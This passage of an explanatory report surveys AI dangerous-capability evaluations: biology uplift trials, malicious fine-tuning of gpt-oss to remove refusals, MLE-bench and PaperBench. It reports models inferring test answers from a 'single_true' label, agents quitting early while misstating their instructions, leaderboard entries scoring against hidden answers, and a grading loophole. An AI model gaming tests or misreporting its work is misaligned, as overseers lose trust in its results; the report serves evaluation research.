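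The gap could narrow as people learn to use these tools, or as the tools get better at demonstrating tasks instead of describing them. The trial also spared participants from having to find equipment and materials and combine the steps into one project, as an attacker would.

Developers supported this trial but did not run it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Anthropic co-sponsored the work, provided part of the funding, and employees of several developers helped with the design and operations. The Forum and another funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design. They registered their analysis plan before they learned which group each participant had been in, and they published their code. The registered plan and published code make the trial easier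 to check than a developer's own, although it was not fully independent of the companies.

### How large a gain matters?

OpenAI's framework still refers to "meaningful" assistance without giving a number, and Hong and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on one. Their own estimate illustrates how difficult a small gain would be to confirm. Suppose that a model really makes people 1.4 times as likely to finish the core tasks, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to 9.2%. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

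n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two completion rates, and z₁ and z₂ again depend on the significance threshold and the power. With a one-sided threshold of 0.05 and 80% power, n is about 1,300, or 2,600 people in all. Nobody is likely to run a laboratory trial of that size for each new model.

Even a clear measurement of uplift would be hard to act on, because the importance of a given uplift depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how much harm each success would do. A trial with volunteers measures neither. If 1,000 people tried something that 5% of them could manage unaided, a 1.4-fold gain would raise the number who succeed from 50 to 70, but if only three people ever tried, it would probably change nothing.

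It also depends on who receives the help. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an essay on the Active Site trial, argues that help for experts matters more and will come first. OpenAI's own reports offer some support for this. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in July 2026 and concluded that the model could give substantial uplift to some people, including laboratory experts with little computational experience, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI's High threshold is about novices, and its Critical threshold covers help for experts only when they are creating a new threat, so neither covers an expert who gets help with a known threat.

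### What the automated tests measure

OpenAI believes that learning laboratory skills is one of the main obstacles for a novice, so it uses four written tests of troubleshooting and tacit knowledge to judge whether a model has reached the High capability level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses the same four tests as the GPT-5.6 card. The thresholds are based on human experts' performance.

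| Test | Format | Threshold | Best GPT-5.6 model | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 questions for Astra (350 for GPT-5.6), some with images; the model must pick every true statement and no false one | 31% | 55.5% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 short-answer questions about errors in published procedures | 54% | 43.5% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
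| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions | 80% | 84.1%, counting refusals as correct | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 short-answer questions about experts' own unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.0% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Some of these thresholds are based on small groups of experts. OpenAI set the TroubleshootingBench threshold at the 80th percentile of scores from 12 scientists with PhDs. For ProtocolQA it tested 19 scientists, and its description of the result has changed. In its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI called 54% the experts' "consensus" score and reported a median of 42%. By July 2026, it was calling 54% the 80th percentile, which is a different measure, even if the two values happen to coincide. Astra's 41.4% is below the threshold under either description, but close to the expert median.

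The last column of the table shows another difficulty. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal can hide knowledge, so the company counts refusals as correct answers to get an upper bound. A model that refused every question would therefore score 100%. On the tacit knowledge test, this adds about 16 questions out of 60 and raises Astra's score above the 80% threshold. SecureBio instead excludes refused questions, which would give Astra 38 correct out of 44, or 86%, also above the threshold. OpenAI also reports very large jumps in some of Astra's scores, which it attributes mostly to safety training rather than a change in ability.

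OpenAI suspects that two of the four tests, tacit knowledge and TroubleshootingBench, are becoming saturated, and it is considering retiring them. GPT-5.6 scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5 on both, which may be noise. A score of 48% seems low for a saturated test. Perhaps some of the remaining questions have disputed answers, the marking is too strict, or the models have stopped improving at this skill. Each explanation has different implications for the risk, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which is correct.

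OpenAI has been more willing to replace its tests for Critical. One test asked models to find the only successful design among five candidates, without telling them that there was only one. Staff who read the transcripts found that some interim versions of Astra had inferred this from a software label containing "single_true". A second test marked answers against another AI model's predictions, so a high score might only have meant that the two models made the same mistakes. OpenAI retired both and introduced three tests based on unpublished experimental results from outside scientists. Astra fell short of the provisional thresholds on all three, and on the one older test that OpenAI kept. This research on the tests themselves changed how the company assessed its next model.

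The trial by Hong and colleagues could help improve written tests because it recorded what people asked and where they got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues wanted test designers to use this kind of material.

### Training a model to be dangerous

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and change them. Safeguards on such a model offer limited protection because a user can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. So before the release, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as it could.

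Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing, though not enough to build a comparable model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. First they rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests, until it refused almost none. Then they trained it on biology tasks while it used a web browser. (They did the same for cybersecurity with other tasks and tools.)

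The training made a large difference on some tests. On one set of free-response questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored higher than the human experts. The altered version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after extra training aimed at that skill. Letting several copies of the model vote on each answer did not help.

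OpenAI then compared the altered gpt-oss with its own o3, which it had placed below High, and with existing open models. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one internal biology test and lower on the others. On four tests run with SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points better than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with a browser. On most of the internal tests, some existing open model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the altered model did not reach High. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

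This training is a much stronger form of elicitation than careful prompting, and a bad result could have stopped OpenAI from releasing the model. Outsiders can attempt something similar because they have the model, although OpenAI described its training only in outline and did not release the altered version.

The comparisons are less reliable than the method. OpenAI didn't give the rival open models the same hostile training, so it probably underestimated what they could do and overestimated how much risk gpt-oss added. But the standard is lenient, since a long series of open models could each add a little to the last and all pass. And the finding that gpt-oss was weaker than o3 is reassuring only if OpenAI was right to place o3 below High. A few weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had decided to treat another model from the o3 family as High.

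### Why OpenAI treats its models as High

That model was ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step research. OpenAI released it on 17 July 2025 with the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), and it was the first model the company treated as High in biology. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was taking a precautionary approach. Fortune (2025) reported that the resulting safeguards included refusing prompts that might help someone make a biological weapon and flagging suspicious requests for expert review.

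OpenAI has applied the same classification to later models, including GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.2-Codex that December and all three versions of GPT-5.6 in July 2026 (Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna). OpenAI had never before rated the smaller members of a model family High in any category. According to the GPT-5.6 card, the models passed the thresholds on three of the four written tests, two of which may be saturated, so OpenAI would "precautionarily" treat them as High, though laboratory studies might eventually change this conclusion. Astra's card, published two months later, repeats the argument.

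OpenAI therefore uses the High rating because it cannot rule the danger out. No published trial has measured a gain in laboratory work that clearly meets its definition. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against biological and other weapons. Its written trials measured a large effect on planning, not laboratory work, and the company said only that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons.

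Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that existing tests are not strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons, mainly because the tests reveal so little. It still considers Anthropic's precautionary safeguards largely justified. This fits OpenAI's earlier point that a missed danger can do far more harm than a false alarm. A company taking such a precaution must be candid that it is acting on a possibility, as OpenAI has been in its system cards.

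Precautions of this kind are easier to adopt than to lift. A low score on a test of an essential skill would be good evidence that a model cannot help much, but a high score shows only that one obstacle may be gone. The persistently low scores on ProtocolQA might therefore have counted for more than they did, but OpenAI weighs the tests together. Laboratory trials could provide better evidence, but they take so long that their results describe old models. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 on models from the previous summer, and Los Alamos published its results for o1 a year after that model came out. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes investing in more laboratory studies while putting safeguards in place before the results arrive. The company has not said how small a measured uplift would have to be for it to remove those safeguards.

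## How does MLE-bench measure machine-learning engineering, and how has it held up?

OpenAI also tracks the danger of AI that improves AI. The worry here is what a model could do for the company that built it, rather than for an attacker, as in tests of biological risk. Much of the work of building an AI model is machine-learning engineering, which means preparing data, writing training code, running experiments and working out why they failed. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) measures how well agents do this work on 75 old competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given dataset.

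The MLE-bench paper argues that agents able to improve their own training code could advance frontier models much faster than human researchers can. If the advances came faster than anyone could understand them, a company might build a model capable of catastrophic harm before it knew how to secure or control it. A high score is therefore a sign of danger as well as of commercially valuable skill.

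OpenAI released MLE-bench on 10 October 2024. All 12 authors did the work at OpenAI, including Aleksander Mądry, who led the Preparedness team when it began. Chan and colleagues offered the benchmark as a measure for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### Turning competitions into a test

Chan and colleagues started from 5,673 completed Kaggle competitions. They dropped the "community" competitions, which go through less vetting, and reviewed the remaining 586 by hand. Each competition they kept was screened by at least two engineers and had to require modern machine-learning skills, have a clear description, and use a score that could be computed offline. They avoided datasets widely used outside Kaggle, because a model's training data is especially likely to include them.

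The 75 that survived had offered $1.9 million in prizes between them. They include spotting cacti in aerial photographs, predicting how quickly mRNA vaccines break down, and finding ink in scans of ancient scrolls. The engineers graded each by how long an experienced person would need to produce a sensible solution, leaving aside the time a computer spends training models:

- 22 are low in complexity (under 2 hours)
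- 38 are medium (2 to 10 hours)
- 15 are high (more than 10 hours)

The 22 easiest form a cheaper version called MLE-bench Lite.

Kaggle often keeps the answers to its test data secret even after a competition ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues made a new test set from the public training data, usually by holding back 10% of it, and rewrote the scoring programs so that anyone can grade a submission on their own computer. Most of the new test sets are large, but a few are tiny. The public data for a competition on kidney images had only eight samples, so three became the test set, and the scroll competition has only one test sample. Scores on these tiny sets depend a good deal on which samples the researchers held back.

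The grading program compares a submission with the final human leaderboard, as if the agent had entered the original competition, and awards medals by Kaggle's rules.

| Number of teams | Places that earn at least bronze | At least silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | best 40% | best 20% | best 10% |
| 100 to 249 | best 40% | best 20% | first 10 |
| 250 to 999 | first 100 | first 50 | first 10, and one more for every 500 teams |
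| 1,000 or more | best 10% | best 5% | first 10, and one more for every 500 teams |

The main score on MLE-bench is the percentage of attempts that win any medal. In a competition with 2,000 teams, the top 14 get gold, the rest of the top 100 get silver, and the rest of the top 200 get bronze. A perfect score would be exceptional for a person, since only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different competitions.

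The comparison with people is loose, though. Human competitors often had weeks or months, while the agents had 24 hours. But some of the competitions date back to 2013, and the agents can use methods developed since. Kaggle awards its Grandmaster title for five gold medals. OpenAI's o1-preview averaged seven per run, but it might not have earned the title against current competitors.

Each agent worked alone on a machine with one mid-range GPU, a chip used to train AI models, and had to submit a file of predictions. It could check the file's format as often as it liked, but not its score. It had to train a model to make the predictions instead of writing them from memory, and it could not look up other people's solutions. A plagiarism detector compared the agent's code with 50 leading public solutions, and a small AI model read the logs for signs of cheating. The small model flagged 14% of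 o1-preview's medal-winning submissions for hand-written predictions, but people checked these and found that all of them were false alarms.

### What the agents could do in 2024

| Model | Scaffold | Valid submissions | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | AIDE | 82.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | AIDE | 54.9% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AIDE | 51.1% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | AIDE | 27.3% | 3.0% |
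| GPT-4o | OpenHands | 52.0% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | MLAB | 44.3% | 0.8% |

The three GPT-4o results in the table differ by a factor of more than ten, although only the scaffold changed. AIDE, which was made for Kaggle, keeps a branching record of candidate programs, picks promising ones to debug or improve, and continues prompting the model until time runs out. MLAB and OpenHands are general-purpose scaffolds, and with them the model often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to use the whole day. A team that had tried only MLAB would have concluded that GPT-4o could hardly do this work. Chan and colleagues made the same point in their slides for a 2025 conference, saying that it is easy to underestimate a model when the software around it is immature.

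Even the best agent, o1-preview, did well mainly on the easy competitions, winning medals in 34.3% of the low-complexity ones, 8.8% of the medium and 10.0% of the high. Agents overloaded their machines' memory and rarely considered how long their programs would take to run. Adding GPUs did not help GPT-4o, which won medals in 9.1% of competitions with no GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, differences small enough to be chance. In the logs the researchers read, it never tried to use the second GPU.

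GPT-4o's medal rate rose slightly, to 11.8%, when Chan and colleagues gave it 100 hours for each competition instead of 24.

### Several tries at each competition

They also measured how much an agent gains from repeated attempts. The measure, called pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. The obvious way to estimate it is to make *k* attempts and see, but a more precise way is to make a larger number, *n*, and calculate what a random choice of *k* of them would contain. If *c* of the *n* attempts at a competition won a medal, then

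pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices that include no winner. The benchmark score is the average over all competitions.

Suppose an agent wins a medal in 2 of 16 attempts at a competition.

- For one try, pass@1 = 1 − 14 ÷ 16 = 12.5%.
- For eight tries, there are 12,870 ways to choose 8 attempts from 16, and 3,003 of them miss both winners, so pass@8 = 1 − 3,003 ÷ 12,870 ≈ 76.7%.

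o1-preview improved much less than this, from 16.9% with one try to 34.1% with eight. If it had had a 16.9% chance in every competition, eight independent tries would have won at least one medal in about 77% of them. So its medals must have been concentrated in a minority of competitions that it could win fairly often, with little or no chance in most of the others.

Chan and colleagues defend pass@k on the grounds that people with an automatic score can run many attempts and keep the best. This is reasonable, but the grader picks the best attempt using the hidden answers, and a real user would have to choose without them. During the 100-hour runs, the number of medals sometimes fell because AIDE had replaced a better solution with a worse one. The 34.1% is therefore an upper estimate of what a user could get from eight runs of o1-preview.

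### Did the models remember the solutions?

Kaggle's competitions and many of their winning solutions are public, so a model may have seen them in training. In early experiments, OpenAI found that the base version of GPT-4, before any training as an assistant, could recite several rows of a well-known Kaggle dataset when given the first few. Copied code is fairly easy to catch, and the plagiarism detector found none in the medal-winning submissions. Detecting whether a model has learned the human winners' general strategy from a discussion page is harder.

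In one of two checks for this kind of contamination, Chan and colleagues measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition's main page and five most popular discussion posts, which are typically by the winners. They used the probability the model assigned to each piece of text given what came before, which tends to be higher for text it saw in training. If memorization were inflating the scores, the agent should have done better on the more familiar competitions, but they found no such relationship.

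OpenAI's researchers also rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to disguise where they came from, removing the competitions' names and every reference to Kaggle. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of the disguised competitions and 8.5% of the originals.

Both results are reassuring, but they do not rule out much. The standard errors for the second experiment imply a 95% interval for the difference from about −2.2 to +2.4 points, so recognising the descriptions could still have accounted for about a quarter of GPT-4o's medals. Some rewritten descriptions also kept identifying details. In a chemistry competition, the rewritten description still gave the "scalar coupling constant" as the target and listed the original data files, which might be enough for a model that had read the winners' posts to recognise the competition. The familiarity test could miss a real benefit from memory if harder competitions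 attract more discussion, because a model would then be most familiar with the competitions it was least likely to win.

The experiments also covered only GPT-4o, and Chan and colleagues explicitly gave no guarantee about later models. Developers now train models on this type of task. *MLExpert* (2026) describes training a model on records of other agents solving Kaggle-style problems, after removing any that overlap with MLE-bench. This prevents the model from learning the answers, but the model still gets a lot of practice at the format.

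### The scores since 2024

Outsiders can repeat this work much more easily than OpenAI's biology study, because OpenAI published the tasks, the grading code and the agents. Inspect Evals' *MLE-bench* is a separate version for the UK government's testing software. The main obstacle is cost, since a single run through all 75 competitions takes up to 1,800 hours of GPU time, and o1-preview read about 127 million tokens (words or parts of words) per run.

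OpenAI also ran a public leaderboard where other groups posted their agents' results. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adds the latest score and collects many earlier ones. The table shows selected results, including those for the agents from *MLEvolve* (2026) and *ScienceFlow* (2026).

| Date | Agent | Model | Time and hardware | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 24 hours, one A10 | 16.9% |
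| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | 24 hours, one H200 | 31.6% |
| September 2025 | R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 12 hours, one V100 | 35.1% |
| December 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 24 hours, two RTX 4090s | 56.4% |
| February 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 12 hours, one H200 | 61.3% |
| August 2026 | ScienceFlow | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 hours, up to two GPUs | 70.2% |
| November 2026 | Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 24 hours, one A100 | 70.7% |
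| November 2026 | Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 48 hours, one A100 | 76.0% |

The progress is real, but small gaps between rows are weak evidence of a difference in ability, because the rows differ in hardware, time limits and access to outside information. For example, Pro² Agent searches the web for suitable methods. Its last two rows are single runs, and the 5.3-point gap between them amounts to four competitions.

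Repeated attempts now add very little, at least for some agents. ScienceFlow won medals in an average of 70.2% of the 75 competitions per run, and it won a medal in at least one of three runs in 54 of them, or 72%. It won medals in roughly the same competitions each time and never won one in the other 21.

Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026) report the highest score so far, 80.0%, in *Praxist*. They ran many attempts at each competition, rejected those that failed an internal integrity check (90,423), and reported the remaining attempt with the highest official score. Because they selected it using the hidden answers, the figure is closer to a pass@k with a large *k* than to the other scores, and they do not compare it with the leaderboard scores.

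Li and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose programming tool. It won medals in 73.3% of the competitions, even though they left five unscored after a screen for severe cheating. In 2024, general-purpose scaffolds had managed 0.8% and 4.4%. The run cost about $38,000, against $3,000 for Praxist with a cheaper model, but the result suggests that the strongest models no longer need software made for Kaggle to do well there.

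### Entries that used the answers

For a while in early 2026, an agent called Disarray led the leaderboard with 77.8%, but OpenAI had marked it as using known leakage, meaning that information about the hidden answers had reached the agent. LoongFlow, at 62.7%, had the same mark. The best entries without that mark scored 61.3%.

The argument behind those marks appears in *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)* (hundredwz, 2026), the request to add LoongFlow to the leaderboard. LoongFlow evolved its solutions by writing many candidate programs, scoring them, and building new ones from the most successful. A commenter, AtrixTang, objected that LoongFlow scored the programs against the hidden test answers. Some programs will fit any particular set of answers partly by luck, and an agent that can see the scores will keep those programs. Kaggle competitors cannot do this because they see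 the final scores only when the competition ends. Another commenter replied that many teams had published no code, so nobody could tell whether their agents did the same.

OpenAI's maintainer accepted the entry on 20 February. OpenAI then added the marks, and later moved both entries to a separate table. But it marked an entry only when the team disclosed the practice, which penalised teams for being open and made a missing mark weak evidence that a team had avoided the practice. Kapso, an unmarked entry that scored 50.7%, stopped as soon as the official grader awarded it a medal, according to its developers' paper. An agent that stops at that point cannot lose the medal by making further changes.

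OpenAI paused new MLE-bench submissions in April 2026. *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* (warlockee, 2026), a request from the following month, mentions the pause and declares that the agent, Orze, received no signals from the hidden test data. The 90.91% score counts 20 medals in 22 competitions, but the list omits a competition on New York taxi fares that belongs to the Lite set and includes one from outside the set in which Orze won gold. On the official 22, Orze won 19 medals, or 86.4%.

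### Faults in the tasks

Some of the competitions are themselves broken. By now OpenAI's maintainers list problems with 11 of the 75.

In four of the competitions, the supplied data reveals the answers. In three of them (on gestures, smartphone locations and kidney images), files supplied with the test data contain the labels or information that makes a near-perfect score easy. In the fourth, the agent has to predict which online requests for free pizza succeeded, but the data includes a column for the giver's username, which is known only if someone gave the pizza.

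Three others have crowded leaderboards, where the top score is barely better than the median and a tiny change in score can win or lose a medal. OpenAI made errors in preparing the data for the remaining four. In one on speech recognition, for instance, some speakers appear in both the training and test sets. In one on chemistry, the molecules in the test set are missing from a file that describes their structure.

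The four leaks can add at most 5.3 points (4 of 75 competitions) to a score on the full benchmark, so they cannot explain the rise in scores since 2024. The faults matter more for the Lite set, because 5 of its 22 competitions are among the 11 faulty ones. Many groups report only Lite scores because that set is much cheaper to run.

Outsiders reported many of these faults, but OpenAI has been slow to fix them. It postponed the fixes because they would have invalidated the scores already on the leaderboard, and by September 2025 it was promising a second version that would include them all. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues were still comparing their agent with others on the original 75 competitions. The delay kept old and new scores comparable, but OpenAI knowingly left errors in a test of dangerous capabilities for more than a year.

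Medals can mislead even when a competition has no errors. *MLE-World* (2026) cites the cactus photograph competition, where 150 human teams share a perfect score of 1. An agent that scores 0.99996 beats almost 88% of the field but wins no medal. In the same study's comparison of agents on 17 tasks, AIDE won gold twice as often as a rival agent. But the rival produced valid submissions far more often and finished about 10 percentile points higher on average, so their ranking depends on the measure. *MLE-World* therefore bases its conclusions on average percentile, which is probably better for tracking gradual progress, since an agent can improve a lot on a hard task before it wins a medal.

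### What a high score says about the danger

An MLE-bench score measures a model and its scaffold together, so a developer who wants to know how dangerous the model is has to separate their contributions. Later work has confirmed how much the scaffold contributes. R&D-Agent, released seven months after the benchmark, raised o1-preview's medal rate from about 17% to 22.4%. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) raised the rate on the Lite set from 39.6% to 47.7% by using better ways of searching through candidate programs.

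More recent differences are larger. Chen and colleagues compared Pro² Agent with a simple coding loop that used the same models. Pro² Agent first works out what is likely to make a task difficult, then looks for methods that address those problems. Its first complete solutions won medals in 57.6% of the Lite competitions, against 12.1% for the simple loop. After five solutions, the rates were 66.7% and 30.3%. The agent in *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) won medals in 40.9% of the Lite set when it started from nothing, and in 77.3% over a longer campaign in which it saved and reused what it had learned.

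All of this makes OpenAI's 16.9% look like a lower bound on what o1-preview could do. It also makes a low score poor evidence that a model is safe, unless the testers used a scaffold about as good as the ones other people will build in the following year. That is hard for an assessment team to do before a release deadline. Making the benchmark public helps because outside groups do much of the elicitation for free, but it may also encourage developers to build the ability it measures.

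High scores are also difficult to interpret because Kaggle competitions leave out parts of real AI research. In 2024, Chan and colleagues wrote that a model able to solve a large fraction of MLE-bench could probably carry out many open-ended machine-learning tasks. Agents now solve about three-quarters of it. But Chan and colleagues also acknowledged that Kaggle supplies a clear problem, tidy data and a score to maximise, while AI researchers have to find the problem and decide how to measure success. A later OpenAI benchmark, PaperBench, used published research papers instead of Kaggle competitions.

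Chen and colleagues provide a rough check on that prediction, because they also ran Pro² Agent on PostTrainBench. In that benchmark, an agent has to train a basic language model to do well on a particular test, such as mathematics or medical conversations, which is much closer to a frontier developer's own work than Kaggle competitions are. Pro² Agent averaged 30.7 points. The best agent they list, Claude Code with Anthropic's Fable 5, averaged 41.8, and the versions released by the models' original developers averaged 51.1. The comparison is uneven, because those developers almost certainly spent far more than a day on one GPU. Still, an agent that wins a medal in 70.7% of Kaggle competitions in a day was well behind professional teams at the work MLE-bench was meant to represent.

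## How does PaperBench test whether AI can reproduce research?

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gives agents recent research papers, rather than old Kaggle competitions, and asks them to rebuild the experiments from scratch. The agent has to work out for itself what code to write, what to run, and whether the results came out right. Starace and colleagues, all at OpenAI, released the benchmark on 2 April 2025, and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published a peer-reviewed version that July.

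OpenAI offered PaperBench as a measure for developers' safety frameworks for much the same reason it offered MLE-bench. A model that can replicate the latest AI research by itself might go on to improve it faster than anyone can assess the risks. OpenAI adds that the same skill could speed up safety research.

### One run from start to finish

The agent starts with the paper, instructions, and an addendum in which the paper's authors clear up ambiguities. It works on a machine with one mid-range GPU and internet access. OpenAI gave its agents up to 12 hours.

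The agent is not allowed to look at the authors' code. Each paper has a blacklist of websites that hold that code or someone else's replication, and a simple program searches the agent's logs for those addresses. After people reviewed the matches, OpenAI set the scores of 10 of its 646 runs to zero. The agent also can't see the marking criteria, so it has to infer from the paper which experiments matter.

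The agent must submit a folder of code with a script that runs all the experiments. OpenAI copies the folder to a fresh machine, runs the script, and grades the code and its output. This separates results that the code generates from numbers the agent typed into a file. OpenAI allowed 12 hours for this step too, but the agents' scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes. Replicating one of these papers takes an expert at least several days, so most of the scripts probably did only a small part of the experimental work.

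### The papers and their marking schemes

PaperBench uses 20 papers that the 2024 ICML conference selected for talks or special notice. OpenAI excluded purely theoretical papers and any that needed several linked machines, a closed model such as GPT-4, or new human participants. These exclusions keep the test practical but leave out the large-scale training runs that make up much of a frontier developer's work. The team approached 42 authors to find 20 who were willing to help.

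Each paper has a rubric, or marking scheme, which two OpenAI engineers drafted and one of the paper's authors checked. The rubric is a tree that divides the whole paper into its main contributions, then into smaller and smaller requirements, and finally into pass-or-fail criteria that an expert could check in under 15 minutes. Each rubric took several weeks to finish. Together they contain 8,316 criteria of three types.

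| Type of criterion | What it asks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Code development | Does the code seem to implement this part of the paper correctly? | 3,674 |
| Execution | Did this step run when the script ran? | 4,076 |
| Result match | Do the new results agree with the paper's? | 566 |

The criteria other than result match give partial credit, which lets PaperBench measure gradual progress. Result-match criteria would be enough in principle, since replicating a paper means matching its results, but nearly every agent would have scored close to zero on those alone.

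The number of criteria ranges from 69 for one paper to 1,963 for another. Starace and colleagues score each paper separately and then take a plain average of the 20 scores, so papers with more criteria don't count for more in the final score.

### How the points add up

Every branch of a rubric has a weight, which reflects its importance relative to the branches beside it. The score for any group of branches is their weighted average:

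score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …)

where each *w* is a weight and each *s* is the score of that branch, from 0 to 1.

Suppose a small rubric has three parts: writing the method's code (weight 1), running two experiments (weight 1) and matching the published results (weight 2). An agent scores 1 for writing all the code correctly, 0.5 for getting one of the two experiments to run, and 0 for matching none of the results.

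score = (1 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) ÷ (1 + 1 + 2) = 1.5 ÷ 4 = 37.5%

The agent has earned more than a third of the marks without reproducing a single finding.

### An AI judge, and a test of the judge

Grading one attempt by hand took experts tens of hours, so OpenAI had a model, o3-mini, do the grading. For each criterion, the model reads the paper, the nearby parts of the rubric and the most relevant files, then decides whether the attempt meets the criterion. This costs about $66 per paper.

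The team built a second benchmark, JudgeEval, to test how far the judge can be trusted. People graded partial replications of five papers, and OpenAI compared the judge's decisions with theirs using the F1 score, which combines the precision and recall of the judge's passes.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose people pass 100 criteria and the judge passes 90, including 75 that people also passed. Precision is then 75 ÷ 90 ≈ 83%, recall is 75 ÷ 100 = 75%, and F1 is about 0.79.

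The o3-mini judge scored 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. Using o1 instead raised the score only to 0.84 and cost $830 per paper. The o3-mini judge was best at checking results (0.94) and worst at checking code (0.72), which requires judging whether a program is correct just by reading it.

Human graders also disagree. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning that also uses expert rubrics, two experts agreed with each other at an F1 of 0.81, and the better AI judges agreed with the experts at about 0.80. PRBench's tasks differ from PaperBench's, so the comparison is rough, but some of the errors counted in JudgeEval may be reasonable disagreement. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested many frontier models as judges of research and coding agents and found that their judgments still contained "substantial noise" on detailed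 criteria. A majority vote over several judgments helped, but each extra vote helped less.

What do these errors do to a score? If the criteria have equal weights, the expected score is

p × a + (1 − p) × b

where *p* is the share of criteria the agent really met, *a* is the chance that the judge passes a criterion the agent met, and *b* is the chance that it passes one the agent did not meet. Take a judge that is right 83% of the time in both cases, so that *a* is 0.83 and *b* is 0.17. An agent that really met 20% of the criteria would score about 30%, and one that met 80% would score about 70%. The errors pull scores towards the middle and make the gap between the agents look smaller than it is.

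OpenAI's judge cannot have wrongly passed 17% of unmet criteria in weak attempts, because one model averaged only 2.6%. It may wrongly pass a much larger share when the code is plausible but wrong. Random mistakes largely cancel out, adding less than two points of noise to the score for a paper with 400 equally weighted criteria, but mistakes that consistently go in one direction do not cancel out.

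The grading also has a possible loophole. When the judge checks a result, it has access to the main script, its log and the output files, but not the rest of the source code. A program that just wrote the paper's published numbers to a file might pass. Starace and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule out loopholes. The agents they tested matched almost no results, so they weren't exploiting this one.

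### The results in 2025

OpenAI used two scaffolds. BasicAgent let the model end its run early. IterativeAgent removed that option and repeatedly prompted the model to take only the next step.

| Model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2% | not tested |
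| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |

With BasicAgent, every model except Claude often quit early, saying that it had finished or had hit a problem it could not solve. Models usually justified stopping by claiming that their instructions asked for only a partial replication. When they could not quit, o1's score nearly doubled while Claude's fell, and the ranking reversed. Starace and colleagues suspected that their prompts happened to suit OpenAI's models. They thought Claude might have stayed ahead if removing the option to quit had been the only change, but they did not test this.

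The totals also make the agents look better at replication than they were. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with BasicAgent met 35.4% of the code criteria by weight, 1.8% of the execution criteria and 0.7% of the result criteria. With IterativeAgent, o1 scored 43.3% for code, 4.5% for execution and 0% for results. Judging by these figures, code carries roughly half the total weight, so an agent could approach 50% by writing excellent code without reproducing any results.

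Scores varied widely between runs. On one paper, o3-mini scored 68.0%, 54.2% and 14.4% in three runs with the same scaffold. OpenAI ran most models three times on each paper and advised others to do several runs.

### How well did people do?

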